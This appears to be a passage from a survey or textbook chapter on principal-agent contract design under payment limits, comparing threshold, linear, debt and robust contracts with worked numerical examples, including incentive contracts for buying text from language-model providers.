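In the example with ten test items and two effort levels, a principal who only wants to minimize the largest payment sets the threshold at seven. If she also values unspent money, she may prefer a higher threshold. The table shows the smallest payments that motivate careful work under each contract.

| Contract | Largest payment | Average pay if careful | Average pay if careless |
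|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 7 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Threshold at 8 | 1.60 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Threshold at 9 | 2.74 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Threshold at 10 | 9.40 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Linear | 3.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Careful work costs the agent 1, so his average pay cannot fall below that. Economists call any average pay above that his rent. Here the rent equals what he could earn by being careless, because the payments are just large enough to make him choose careful work.

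Moving the bar from seven to eight raises the largest payment by 0.19 and removes almost two thirds of the rent. Moving it from nine to ten more than triples the largest payment and saves only 0.02 on average. A principal with a little budget to spare would probably choose eight, and few would choose ten. A bar of six has both a higher largest payment (1.69) and a higher average cost (1.64) than a bar of seven.

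Under a cap, the principal looks for outcomes whose probability rises by the most percentage points when the agent works. To keep average pay low, she looks for outcomes that become many times more likely when he works. Promising one unit of money for a score of exactly seven costs her 0.20 on average and adds 0.08 to the incentive, or 42 per cent of the cost. The incentive is 85 per cent of the cost for a score of eight, 96 per cent for nine and 99 per cent for ten.

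She therefore pays the least on average if she rewards only a perfect score. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that under MLRP a min-pay contract for the most expensive action can always take this form. Saig and colleagues consider it impractical for buying a classifier, because a perfect score becomes exponentially less likely as the test gets longer. With the success rates used here, a careful agent gets all of 50 items right about once in 70,000 attempts, so the prize would have to be about 70,000 times his cost of effort, and even a slight dislike of risk would lead him to refuse the contract.

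A cap on payments turns this contract into a threshold. Suppose the principal can pay at most 2 and wants the lowest average payment. She starts with the best outcome and works down, promising the full 2 for a ten and for a nine. These two payments give an incentive of 0.73, so she adds 1.05 for an eight to bring it to 1. Her average payment is then 1.07. The payment for an eight is partial only because the scale is coarse, as in the examples with three actions.

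### A general result for capped payments

Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, prove the corresponding result for output on a continuous scale. Their agent either works or shirks, both sides are indifferent to risk, and every payment must lie between 0 and a cap M. For any contract t within these limits, there is a threshold contract that pays M for output above a bar and 0 below it, with the bar set so that an agent who works earns the same on average as under t. An agent who shirks then earns less on average than under t, unless the two contracts are identical.

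The threshold contract pays at least as much as t above the bar and no more than t below it. For an agent who works, these gains and losses cancel on average, so the two contracts cost the principal the same. An agent who shirks reaches the outputs above the bar relatively less often, so his losses outweigh his gains. The threshold contract therefore gives a stronger incentive to work.

The linear contract in the ten-item example pays a careful agent 2.67 on average. With the same cap of 3.33, the principal could pay him the same average by giving 3.33 for eight or more, 2.02 for seven and nothing for fewer. A careless agent would then earn 0.42 on average instead of 1.67, so the incentive to be careful would rise from 1 to 2.25. This is more than she needs, so she can raise the threshold and pay less.

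To minimize the average payment, the principal sets the highest output threshold that still motivates the agent to work. In an example from the paper, output averages 1.5 if the agent works and 0 if he does not, with a variance of 1.5 in both cases. Working costs him 0.9. No contract motivates him to work if the cap on payment is below 1.96. The table shows the results for higher caps.

| Cap | Bar | Chance of the bonus | Average pay |
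|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 65% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3.55 | 5% | 0.94 |

As the cap rises, the principal offers a larger prize for a rarer result, and the agent's rent shrinks towards zero. Cetemen and colleagues find that reviewing the work partway through can also help when the cap is tight.

The rent does not always vanish. If work costs c and makes the agent Λ times as likely to earn the bonus, the smallest bonus that motivates him leaves him a rent of

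c / (Λ − 1).

With the bar at eight in the ten-item example, a careful agent passes 12.4 times as often as a careless one (Λ = 12.4), and the rent is 0.09. With normally distributed output, the principal can make Λ as large as she likes by raising the bar. But if she tests only one item, Λ is 1.6 and she cannot raise the bar to increase it. The agent's rent is then 1.67, and raising the cap above 4 does not change it.

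### Borrowers and lenders

*Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices* (Innes, 1990) studies an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money to start a project. The entrepreneur is the agent because he chooses the hidden effort, and both sides are indifferent to risk. He can't repay more than the project brings in, and the investor adds no money afterwards. The most he can receive is therefore the project's whole output, a ceiling that rises with the result.

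A chapter of lecture notes on corporate finance, *Hidden Action and Security Design*, derives the best contract for this problem. Each unit the entrepreneur receives after a given output contributes to the objective in proportion to

1 + μ × (proportional change in that output's probability when effort rises) − λ.

μ is the value of a stronger incentive and λ is the value of money to the investor. The expression does not depend on how much the entrepreneur already receives after that output, so he should receive as much as possible if it is positive and nothing if it is negative. Under MLRP it changes from negative to positive once as output rises, so the entrepreneur gets nothing below a bar and the whole output above it. Innes called this a "live-or-die" contract. The only difference from a threshold contract under a fixed cap is that the reward is the whole output instead of a fixed sum.

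Real loans do not work like this, and Innes offered a reason. Suppose each correct item in the ten-item example brings in 1, and the entrepreneur receives 9.40 for a perfect score and nothing otherwise. The investor gets 9 if nine items are correct but only 0.60 if all ten are, so she would gain by spoiling an item. An entrepreneur with nine correct items could secretly borrow 1, report an output of 10 and collect 9.40. Innes ruled out such contracts by requiring that the investor's return never fall as output rises.

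The entrepreneur can then gain at most 1 from each extra correct item, so his pay is a sum of bonuses of up to 1 each for reaching one item, two items and so on. A bonus for reaching ten items adds 99 per cent of its average cost to his incentive, compared with 97 per cent for nine, 92 per cent for eight and 80 per cent for seven. The best contract therefore pays the bonuses for the highest numbers of items in full and leaves out those for the lowest. This is a debt contract, in which the investor receives everything up to a fixed sum and the entrepreneur keeps the rest.

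The next table shows the most an investor can expect to receive while the entrepreneur still has a reason to work carefully.

| Contract | Entrepreneur keeps | Investor's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output | A third of every result | 5.33 |
| Debt | Everything above 7.15 | 6.94 |
| Reward for a perfect score only | 9.40 out of 10 | 6.99 |

The project brings in 8 on average and careful work costs 1, so no contract can give the investor more than 7. Debt comes very close to this, and requiring that her return never fall as output rises lowers her payoff by only 0.05. Selling her a share of the output is much worse for her, because the entrepreneur then keeps part of the money from results he could easily reach without effort.

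Georgiadis argues in *Debt Contracts & Credit Rationing* that when a project can only succeed or fail, the need to motivate the borrower can prevent a worthwhile loan. Suppose success brings in 10, failure brings in nothing, and effort costs the borrower 1 and raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. The borrower will work only if he keeps at least 3.33 after a success, so a lender can expect at most 5.33 back. If the project costs 6 to start, it would produce an average gain of 1 after all costs, but the borrower can start it only if he has at least 0.67 of his own to invest.

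### When the borrower should keep the first part

Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, found a test for whether debt is the best contract. They keep Innes's main assumptions, including that neither side's return may fall as output rises. Output Π depends on effort a and a random shock θ. Their test uses what they call the critical ratio,

[f(θ) / (1 − F(θ))] × [Π_a / Π_θ].

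The first factor is the hazard rate, the density of the shock at θ given that the shock is at least θ. The second is how much of the shock a little extra effort can replace without changing output. Their product is the proportional increase in the chance of reaching a given output when the agent works a little harder.

If the ratio rises with the shock, rewards for high output are the most effective, and the best contract is debt. If it falls, the best contract is a capped bonus, under which the agent keeps output up to a limit and the principal takes everything above it. If it is constant, rewards are equally effective across the whole range of output, and a linear contract is among the best.

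In the earlier example, the fund manager's effort mainly affects the low end of returns, so his bonus should stop rising at a moderate return. The ratio is constant if, for example, extra exploration doubles the chance of finding oil but doesn't affect the size of the field. Effort then doubles the chance of reaching any positive output, so the explorer might as well receive a fixed share.

MLRP always makes the critical ratio rise, but the ratio can also rise without MLRP, so debt is optimal in more cases than Innes had shown. The abstract of the published version, *The form of incentive contracts* (2012), describes the condition for debt as a hazard rate of output that decreases with effort. In the ten-item example, this means that an agent who gets at least a given number of items right is less likely to get exactly that number if he was careful. Among agents with at least eight items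 right, 45 per cent of the careful ones and 80 per cent of the careless ones have exactly eight.

The case for debt also assumes that the borrower does not mind risk. Under a debt contract, he receives nothing after a bad result, even if he worked hard. Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003) point out in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics* that debt is no longer optimal in Innes's model if the borrower dislikes risk.

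Debt is again the best initial contract in a model where the investor can observe effort but cannot prove it in court. The two sides can renegotiate before the output is known, and the entrepreneur has all the bargaining power when they do. Debt first gives him a strong reason to work. Once he has done so, the two sides can replace it with a contract that exposes him to less risk. Convertible debt, which the investor can exchange for something closer to a share in the firm, works equally well. This resembles start-ups that borrow first and sell shares later, though the model assumes an investor who follows the work closely, as venture capitalists often do.

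### Which extra information is worth buying

Limits on pay also affect which additional signals of effort are useful. In Holmström's 1979 model, any signal that adds information about effort helps the principal write a better contract. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that such a signal may not help when payments have a floor or a ceiling.

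In one example, output is high with probability 2/3 if the agent works and 1/4 if he shirks. The principal can also observe a signal with two values. Low output together with one value is three times as likely after shirking as after work, and low output together with the other is only 1.5 times as likely. When output is high, the signal adds no information about effort. The principal already pays the agent nothing when output is low, so she cannot use the extra information and should not pay for it.

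If the agent's liability is the only limit, the principal pays only for the outcome that is the strongest evidence of effort, so further evidence matters only at that outcome. If the principal's payments also have a ceiling, she pays either the minimum or the maximum at every output, and further evidence matters only at the threshold between the two. Chaigneau and colleagues conclude that a firm may reasonably decline to investigate whether a very bad or very good result was due to luck. Critics of executive pay often complain that firms reward luck, and they tend to cite extreme results of this kind, such as profits after a spike in the oil price.

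This is also why the two-stage test described earlier added items only after a score of six or seven. After a score of two or ten, extra items would almost never change the principal's decision.

### Agents who dislike risk

All these contracts push payments to their limits because each unit of money is worth the same to the agent. If he dislikes risk, each additional unit is worth less to him than the last, so a large reward for a single outcome is an expensive way to motivate him. Suppose the agent in the ten-item example values a payment of t at √t. A bonus paid only for a perfect score would then have to be about 88 and would cost the principal 9.5 on average, while a bonus of 2 for a score of seven or more would cost her 1.76.

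Holmström's 1979 paper gives a formula for the best contract in such cases. With two effort levels, and no binding limit on payments, it is

1 / u′(t(j)) = λ + μ × [1 − f(j | low) / f(j | high)],

where u′ is the value to the agent of a little more money. The left side is what it costs the principal to make him slightly better off after outcome j. The number λ reflects how much he needs to accept the job, and μ reflects how hard it is to motivate him. The term in brackets is larger for outcomes that point more strongly to high effort, so he receives more for them.

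For an agent who is indifferent to risk, the left side is always 1 but the right side varies with the outcome. The two sides cannot be equal at every outcome, so the best contract sets payments at their limits. If the agent dislikes risk, the left side rises with his pay, so a payment between the limits can make the two sides equal. Pay then rises gradually with the evidence of effort. The increase need not be linear, although Holmström and Milgrom later derived linear pay for an agent who adjusts his effort over time.

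The table gives the contract with the lowest average cost when payments cannot be negative and the agent values money at its square root. It also shows what happens when the principal adds a cap.

| Score | No cap | Cap of 2.2 | Cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.49 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Average pay if careful | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.76 |

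Without a cap, pay rises quickly between scores of seven and eight and then levels off, because an eight is already strong evidence of care. A cap of 2.2 lowers the highest payments, so the principal makes up for it by paying more for a seven. A cap of 2 is the lowest that can still motivate care, and it leaves her with only the plain threshold contract.

### A rare and severe penalty

Holmström's formula does not always have a solution, as James Mirrlees showed in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (written in 1975, published in 1999). Suppose output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 if the agent works and 0 if he does not. Effort again costs him 1. The principal pays a fixed wage but imposes a penalty if output falls below a very low bar. The next table shows how much each penalty hurts the agent, in the same units as his cost of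 effort.

| Bar | Penalty needed | Chance that a hard-working agent suffers it | His average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 16% | 0.46 |
| −2 | 47 | 0.13% | 0.06 |
| −4 | 32,000 | 0.00003% | 0.01 |

With the lowest bar, the agent works hard, almost always receives the fixed wage and loses hardly anything on average from the threat. The principal pays nearly what she would if she could watch him. She can get as close to that amount as she likes by lowering the bar and increasing the penalty, but there is no best contract because a harsher one always does slightly better.

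A huge prize for a perfect score can motivate an agent who is indifferent to risk, because he values it in full. An agent who dislikes risk would discount the prize heavily but would greatly fear a large loss, so the threat of a severe penalty for a very bad outcome can motivate him instead. This argument holds only if penalties can hurt him without limit and some outcomes are bad enough to be almost conclusive evidence of shirking.

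This contract also requires very precise knowledge of extreme events. If the standard deviation in the example is 1.2 instead of 1, the agent's average loss at a bar of −4 rises from 0.01 to 0.49. He might then refuse a contract that the principal thought almost harmless. Limited liability rules out such contracts in any case.

### Salaries with a floor and a ceiling

In the 2006 version of *Moral hazard with bounded payments* (later published with Jewitt, 2008), Kadan and Swinkels add floors and ceilings on payments to Holmström's problem. A minimum wage or an agent's lack of wealth might set a floor. A ceiling might come from public pressure on a charity or a firm's reluctance to let sales staff earn more than their managers. For much of the 1980s, Swedish labour law set both by fixing a pay band for each profession.

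For a given level of effort, the best contract pays the amount given by Holmström's formula when that amount lies between the floor and the ceiling, and otherwise pays whichever limit is nearer. If there is only a floor, pay is flat up to some result and then rises, much like the payoff of a stock option. Sales staff have such a contract if they receive a base salary plus commission on sales above a minimum level. So do authors who keep their advance if a book sells badly and earn royalties if it sells well.

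The flat part is especially long if the agent would accept the job anyway. The principal should then pay nothing extra for results below the point where additional effort most improves the chance of doing better. In the ten-item example, this means no pay for six or fewer items, whether or not the agent dislikes risk. A firm that adds incentives to its managers' existing salaries should reward only share prices above a certain level, probably not far below the current price. Options can do this, whereas shares also pay managers for results that are likely without extra effort.

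The effect of a higher minimum payment depends on whether the firm was paying just enough to keep its workers. Suppose a shop pays the minimum wage plus commission on sales above a target, and the minimum wage rises. If the shop was paying just enough to keep its workers, the best way to get the same effort is to raise both the target and the commission rate. If the workers were already earning more than they needed to stay, the new contract pays them more at every level of sales.

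These results hold effort fixed, but the principal may ask for a different amount of effort when the limit changes. Without a floor, she might want a contract that makes a salesperson pay the firm $10,000 after a bad period. If payments cannot be negative, she might instead choose one that never pays less than $20,000. An observer who saw that nobody earned the minimum could wrongly conclude that the floor had no effect. Kadan and Swinkels show that the contract can change in this way only if the principal's profit, plotted against effort, would have more than one peak without the limits.

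### Bonuses that depend on trust, and sales quotas

Sometimes the limit on pay is what the parties can credibly promise. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies a principal and an agent who work together repeatedly but cannot ask a court to enforce a bonus, perhaps because performance is hard to prove. The principal pays a promised bonus only if the relationship is worth more to her than the money, and the agent accepts a deduction only if it is worth more to him. The gap between the highest and lowest payment therefore cannot exceed the value of continuing the relationship.

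If working together creates a gain of s per period compared with parting, and the interest rate per period is r, the relationship's future value is s/r. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, the principal in the ten-item example could credibly promise a bonus of 1.41 only if the gain was at least 0.141 per period. If the gain is smaller, no threshold, including seven, secures careful work.

Levin assumed that both sides are indifferent to risk and that MLRP and Rogerson's convexity condition hold. The best contract with hidden effort is then a one-step threshold contract, which pays the agent the highest credible amount if the result is evidence of more effort and the lowest if it is not. The reason is the same as under a fixed budget, but here the two sides can raise the cap by making their relationship more valuable.

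Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, explained differently why many salespeople get a fixed bonus for meeting a quota. In his model, salespeople cannot pay fines, and they earn more than they could elsewhere, so the firm does not have to raise their pay to keep them. The firm wants to motivate effort while giving away as little of this extra pay, or rent, as possible. A fixed bonus can do this by concentrating the reward at the level of sales where it is most effective.

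Poblete and Spulber's ratio helps explain when that level is a quota in the middle of the range. Suppose extra effort has a larger proportional effect on the chance of reaching 100 sales than on the chance of reaching any other level, such as 50 or 150. If nothing limits how steeply pay can rise, the firm should put the whole reward at 100. Under Innes's limits on steepness, it would have to spread the reward over a range around 100. *Incentive Contracting under Limited Liability* (Park, 1995) also considered a performance bonus for an agent who is indifferent to risk but cannot afford to rent the job from the principal.

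### The results side by side

The table assumes that better results are evidence of higher effort, except where it mentions Poblete and Spulber's ratio. "Floor" means that the agent never has to pay the principal.

| What is limited | Agent's attitude to risk | Best contract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and fixed cap, with no value placed on unspent money | Indifferent | Full budget for every outcome that effort makes more likely (two effort levels) | Saig and colleagues |
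| Floor and fixed cap, with the lowest average pay | Indifferent | The cap for reaching the highest bar that still secures effort | Cetemen and colleagues |
| Floor only | Indifferent | Payment for the best outcome alone | Chaigneau and colleagues |
| Floor, and pay no higher than output | Indifferent | Whole output above a bar, nothing below | Innes |
| Floor, and neither side's return may fall as output rises | Indifferent | Debt if the critical ratio rises, a capped bonus if it falls | Innes; Poblete and Spulber |
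| Floor, with an agent who earns more than he could elsewhere | Indifferent | Fixed bonus for meeting a quota | Oyer |
| Gap between payments, set by the value of the relationship | Indifferent | One-step bonus | Levin |
| No binding limit on payments, and no outcome that is almost conclusive evidence of shirking | Dislikes risk | Pay that rises gradually with the evidence of effort | Holmström |
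| No limit on penalties, and some outcomes that are almost conclusive evidence of shirking | Dislikes risk | Fixed wage with a rare, severe penalty | Mirrlees |
| Floor, cap or both | Dislikes risk | Holmström's schedule, flat wherever it meets a limit | *Moral hazard with bounded payments* |

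## Choosing a contract without full knowledge of the agent

The budgets calculated so far are for a principal who knows what each action costs the agent and how likely it is to produce each result. A real principal has to estimate these numbers. Some errors in her estimates do more harm under a linear contract than under a threshold contract, even though the threshold contract seems harder to design because she has to choose the threshold.

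### When the bar is in the wrong place

Suppose the principal in the ten-item example has a budget of 3.33, just enough for a linear contract to motivate careful work. If she instead offers the full 3.33 as a bonus for seven or more correct items, working carefully raises the agent's average pay by 2.36, well above the 1 that it costs him.

Suppose the test is harder than she thought. A careless agent gets each item right with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, and a careful one with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. A careful agent then reaches seven correct items only 17 per cent of the time. The bonus makes care worth 0.57 to him, so he is careless. Under the linear contract, care still adds three correct items on average, which earns him exactly 1, so he is careful.

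Suppose instead that the test is as hard as she expected, but the careful agent's success rate is only 0.7, lower than she thought. He gets at least seven items right 65 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for a careless agent, so care raises his expected bonus by 1.59. Under the linear contract, care adds only two correct items on average, which raises his expected pay by 0.67, so he will be careless.

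The table shows the smallest budget that secures careful work in each case.

| Success rates (careless, careful) | Linear | Bar at 7 | Bar at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8, as expected | 3.33 | 1.41 | 1.69 |
| 0.2 and 0.5, a harder test | 3.33 | 5.85 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 and 0.7, a less able agent | 5.00 | 2.09 | 2.12 |

Misjudging the difficulty of the test does not harm the linear contract if the gap between the two average scores stays the same, but overestimating the gap weakens the contract in proportion. A large mistake about difficulty can undermine a threshold contract, because effort may then make little difference to whether the agent reaches the bar. Small mistakes matter much less: if the success rates are 0.45 and 0.75, the bar at seven needs a budget of 1.48 instead of 1.41.

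The principal overestimated the agent's ability, and the threshold payment still motivated him to take care only because she had money to spare. If she had offered 1.41, care would have been worth 0.68 to him and he would have been careless. A fair comparison therefore has to count the spare budget as part of the threshold payment's advantage.

A principal who considers all three cases possible can keep threshold pay and set the bar at six. A budget of 2.70 is then enough to motivate careful work in every case, whereas a linear contract needs 5. The more lenient bar costs her a little if her estimates are right but saves her a lot if the test is too hard.

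### Estimating effort from a small pilot

Saig and colleagues tested how well a client can set a contract from limited data. Their client does not know how a classifier's accuracy improves with more training examples, but she has a small pilot dataset. She trains a few classifiers on parts of it, fits a curve to their accuracy, and extends the curve to the much larger training sets a provider could buy. The curve has the form a − b × n⁻ᶜ, where n is the number of training examples. She then writes the contract as if the curve were correct.

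With a fixed number of pilot examples, the client can repeat small training runs to reduce random error, or make single runs on larger sets so that she has to extend the curve less far. Using larger sets mattered much more than repeating runs. With about 190 pilot examples and one run at each size, the contract led the provider to train on roughly 30 times as many examples as the client had. The multiple was only about 10 for the smallest pilots, and it fell to about 10 again as the pilot approached 1,000 examples.

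Overestimating the accuracy that a large training set would give did much more harm than underestimating it. When the client overestimated it even slightly, the provider used the smallest training set available and accuracy collapsed. Saig and colleagues attribute this to setting the accuracy required for payment too high. When she underestimated it, she lost a little accuracy, and the loss grew gradually with the error.

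The ten-item example shows why a small overestimate can do so much damage. With a bonus of 1.41 for seven correct items, the agent only just prefers to be careful. If his success rate when careful is 0.79 instead of 0.8, care is worth only 0.97 to him and he stops being careful. If the rate is 0.81, he is careful and the principal has offered slightly more than she had to. Raising the bonus by a tenth, to 1.56, would keep him careful down to a success rate of about 0.77. A principal who relies on estimates should therefore aim for less effort than her budget could buy if the estimates were exact.

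### When the principal does not know the agent's costs

A client can often learn from past data how good different kinds of work are, but not what they cost the provider. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a client who buys text from a firm with several language models. The firm charges a fixed price for each token (a short piece of text), so it gains by secretly using a cheaper model. The client knows how each model tends to score on a quality test, but all she knows about running costs is that the best model costs at most b more than the cheapest.

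A contract is cost-robust if it makes the best model the firm's best choice whatever the costs are within this limit. The client must allow for the possibility that every weaker model saves the firm the full b. The smallest budget that works is

B = b / (1 − R),

where R is the lowest total error of a statistical test that has to tell the best model apart from all the others, counting the worst case among them. This extends the link between contracts and tests from two actions to any number.

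Not knowing the agent's costs can make the best contract simpler. Under MLRP, the cost-robust contract with the smallest budget is always a threshold contract, however many actions there are. If every alternative might have the same low cost, the agent is most tempted by the one whose results look most like the best model's, so a threshold that deters the agent from choosing it also rules out the others.

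In the ten-item example with passable work, a principal who knows that passable work costs 0.45 and careful work 1 needs a budget of 1.46. If she knows only that no alternative saves the agent more than 1, she has to offer 2.40 for eight or more correct items, which is 64 per cent more. The 2024 paper proves that the uninformed budget is at most b/a times the informed one, where a is the smallest amount that any alternative saves. Here that limit is 1/0.55, or 1.82.

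Not knowing the agent's costs had a smaller effect in tests with three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. Another model, GPT-4, scored their answers from 1 to 10. Among contracts under which pay never falls as the score rises, not knowing the costs raised the lowest average payment from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens, or 15 per cent. It raised the smallest budget from $6.16 to $6.63, or about 8 per cent, although the paper gives the increase as 1.7 per cent. The contract with the smallest budget paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base amount for most scores, and extra for the highest.

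Saig and colleagues also looked at programming tasks that a program either passes or fails. Uncertainty about costs raised the necessary payment by about 15 per cent on both benchmarks. The easier benchmark required the higher payment, because the small models did nearly as well on it as the large one.

### Learning by trial and error

A principal who hires many agents in turn can try different contracts and watch the results. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies how quickly she can learn this way. In each round she offers a contract with payments between 0 and 1, a new agent responds, and she sees only the outcome. Her regret is the total profit she loses over T rounds compared with using the best single contract throughout.

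If she considers only linear contracts, the lowest regret she can be sure of grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If she considers every possible contract for m outcomes, it grows at least as fast as

T^(1 − 1/(m + 2)).

For a ten-item test, which has eleven possible outcomes, halving the average loss per round takes about 8 times as many rounds with linear contracts and at least 2¹³ (8,192) times as many with unrestricted ones, ignoring constants.

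Linear contracts are easier to learn because offering slightly more than the best share leaves the principal with almost as much. In the example with idle, moderate and hard work, the agent starts to work hard at a share of 0.5, which leaves the principal with 3. At 0.51 he still works hard and she keeps 2.94, but at 0.49 he drops to moderate work and she keeps only 2.04. She can therefore try shares at small, regular intervals, and one of them will be slightly above the best share and nearly as good.

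With unrestricted contracts, slightly raising the payment for one outcome can reduce effort, as the payment for a middling outcome did in the same example. The principal can still safely give the agent a small share of whatever she would have kept after each outcome. But this helps her only if she starts from roughly the right pattern of payments, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

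A ten-item test has only ten bars to compare, and Zhu and colleagues do not show that threshold contracts are hard to learn. Under MLRP, raising the bonus for a fixed bar never reduces effort, so setting the bonus too high is also safe. Setting the bar too high is the dangerous mistake, as it was in the pilot experiments.

The hardest cases in the proof also have an exponential number of actions. The survey by Dütting and colleagues describes later work that avoids the exponential data requirement when the agent has few actions, or when effort makes better results more likely at a diminishing rate. Whether MLRP alone is enough is an open question. For linear contracts, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) proves that the amount of data needed to find a nearly optimal share does not depend on the number of actions or outcomes. This amount is of the same order as that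 needed to measure the performance of a single contract.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

An agent may also have options that the principal has never considered, such as a shortcut that produces good-looking results. Holmström and Milgrom suggested in 1987 that the "great robustness" of linear rules explained their popularity, but doubted that a traditional model could show it. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) proves that linear contracts are robust when each contract is judged by its worst possible performance. In its model, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have any others as well. Neither side minds risk, payments cannot be negative, and the principal wants profit.

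A linear contract guarantees the principal a minimum payoff even when she doesn't know every action the agent can take. Suppose she pays him a third of output, and an action she knows about would leave him with 400 after his costs. He will choose an unknown action only if it also leaves him with at least 400, so his pay must be at least 400. Since she keeps twice what he receives, she gets at least 800.

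If a known action yields R on average and costs the agent c, a share of α guarantees the principal

(1 − α) × (R − c/α).

The best share is the square root of c/R. In the example with idle, moderate and hard work, hard work yields 6 and costs 2, so the best share is 0.58 and guarantees her 1.07. The bonus of 3 for a good outcome, which earned her 3.5 when she knew all the actions, guarantees only 0.67. With that bonus, the agent nets 0.5 from hard work, but he would net slightly more from a costless shortcut that produces a good outcome just over one time in six. She would then receive 7 and pay 3 about one time in six, and get nothing otherwise. The bonus with the best guarantee is about 4.1, and it guarantees her 1.00, which is still less than the 1.07 from the best share.

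Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. He starts with any contract and plots pay against output. Each action the agent might take has an average output and an average pay, which together give a point within the region that the contract's graph spans. The agent takes only actions that pay him at least what he can secure from known actions. Carroll finds the point among these that is worst for the principal and draws a straight line through it that lies on or above the whole contract.

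The line is itself a contract that pays at least as much as the original contract for every output, so the agent can secure at least as much as before. Along the line, the principal's income rises linearly with the agent's, so her guarantee is no lower than before. For the bonus of 3, the line runs from zero pay at zero output to a pay of 3 at an output of 7, which gives the agent three sevenths of output. This contract guarantees the principal 0.95 instead of 0.67, with the same largest payment.

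The theorem covers only contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that, whenever a share above zero is optimal, she can get a strictly better guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts. Randomizing helps her only if she thinks it protects her against the worst case.

### When she knows only the averages

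In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues study a principal who knows all of the agent's actions, their costs and their average outcomes, but not the probabilities of particular outcomes. Under this different kind of uncertainty, a linear contract again gives the highest guaranteed profit.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a short proof that no contract has a better worst case than a linear one. In one possible case, only the lowest and highest outcomes ever occur. Any contract then pays the same on average as the straight line joining its payments for these two outcomes. Linear pay depends only on the averages, so the line performs equally well in every case. The original contract does no better than the line in this case and may do worse in others.

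With several tasks there is no single lowest and highest outcome, so Zuo uses a longer argument to show that a fixed rate for each task gives the best guarantee. For teams whose members also face this uncertainty and plan for the worst, the paper proves that any nonlinear contract leads to no effort.

In the example with idle, moderate and hard work, the best linear contract earns the principal 3 whatever probabilities produce the averages. Suppose she instead pays a bonus of 3 for a good outcome, and every piece of work turns out either worthless or good. To produce the same averages, hard work must then give a good outcome six times in seven and moderate work four times in seven. The agent works moderately, and the principal earns 2.29.

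### Do these guarantees hold under a cap?

Both theorems concern profit and do not cap payments, so they do not directly apply to a principal who wants to motivate effort with a limited budget.

If she knows only averages, the case for linear pay carries over in full. Suppose again that only the lowest outcome, 0, and the highest, m, ever occur. The extra pay for action a over action b is then

[t(m) − t(0)] × [E(a) − E(b)] / m.

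Under the cap, t(m) − t(0) is at most B, so no contract can give a stronger incentive than the full linear contract, which gives this incentive whatever the probabilities are. A stronger incentive of this kind never leads the agent to an action with a lower average outcome, so no other contract guarantees the principal more.

A threshold has no such guarantee. In the ten-item example, a careful agent could average 8 by scoring 10 half the time and 6 otherwise. A careless agent could average 5 by scoring 7 five times out of seven and 0 otherwise. The careless agent would then earn a bonus for scoring 7 or more more often than the careful one. But these distributions are very strange, and impossible if the items are independent and equally difficult, because the average then fixes all the probabilities. The guarantee matters more when a single mistake can spoil every item at once, or when the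 principal has seen too few results to know how they vary.

If pay is capped at B, the straight line in Carroll's proof may rise above B, and the principal has to cut it off there. The capped contract still pays at least as much as the original after every outcome and never more than the line, so its guarantee is at least as good as the original's. A principal who wants only output and doesn't know every action available to the agent therefore does best with pay that rises in proportion to output until it reaches the cap and then stays flat.

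Suppose the budget is 3.33 and the agent in the ten-item example may have unknown shortcuts. The linear contract guarantees an average of 5.00 correct items, a contract that rises evenly to the full budget at nine items guarantees 5.19, and a bonus for seven or more guarantees only 4.05. Under the bonus, the agent might prefer a trick that takes no effort and scores exactly seven 58 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. The principal could then get worse results than from ordinary careless work, which averages 5. But the two contracts that rise with the score guarantee hardly more than that average, and if there are no shortcuts, the bonus secures careful work for less than half the budget. The guarantee matters more to the principal if agents could easily find such a trick.

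### Agents of unknown ability

*Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) defends linear pay without relying on a worst-case assumption. In its model, the principal knows how much effort each action takes and how common each cost of effort is among agents, but not this particular agent's cost. She maximizes average profit.

Alon and colleagues find that enough uncertainty about the agent's ability rules out the very large losses that linear pay can otherwise cause. Suppose the principal and the agent each receive half of the output. An agent with a cost of 1 per unit of effort then makes the same choices as an agent with a cost of 2 who keeps all of the output. If abilities vary widely, the able agents the principal hires produce much of what less able agents would have produced with full incentives, and her half of this is a reasonable share of the total.

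For instance, suppose higher costs are never more common than lower ones, and agents with up to three times the lowest cost account for no more than a third of the possible total value. The best linear contract then earns at least a ninth of that value. If costs can be as low as zero, it earns at least a quarter. These fractions are low, but they do not shrink as the number of actions grows, and they are measured against all the value that agents could create, which is more than any contract could earn. If costs are spread evenly between zero and a level too high for work to be worthwhile, a linear contract is optimal.

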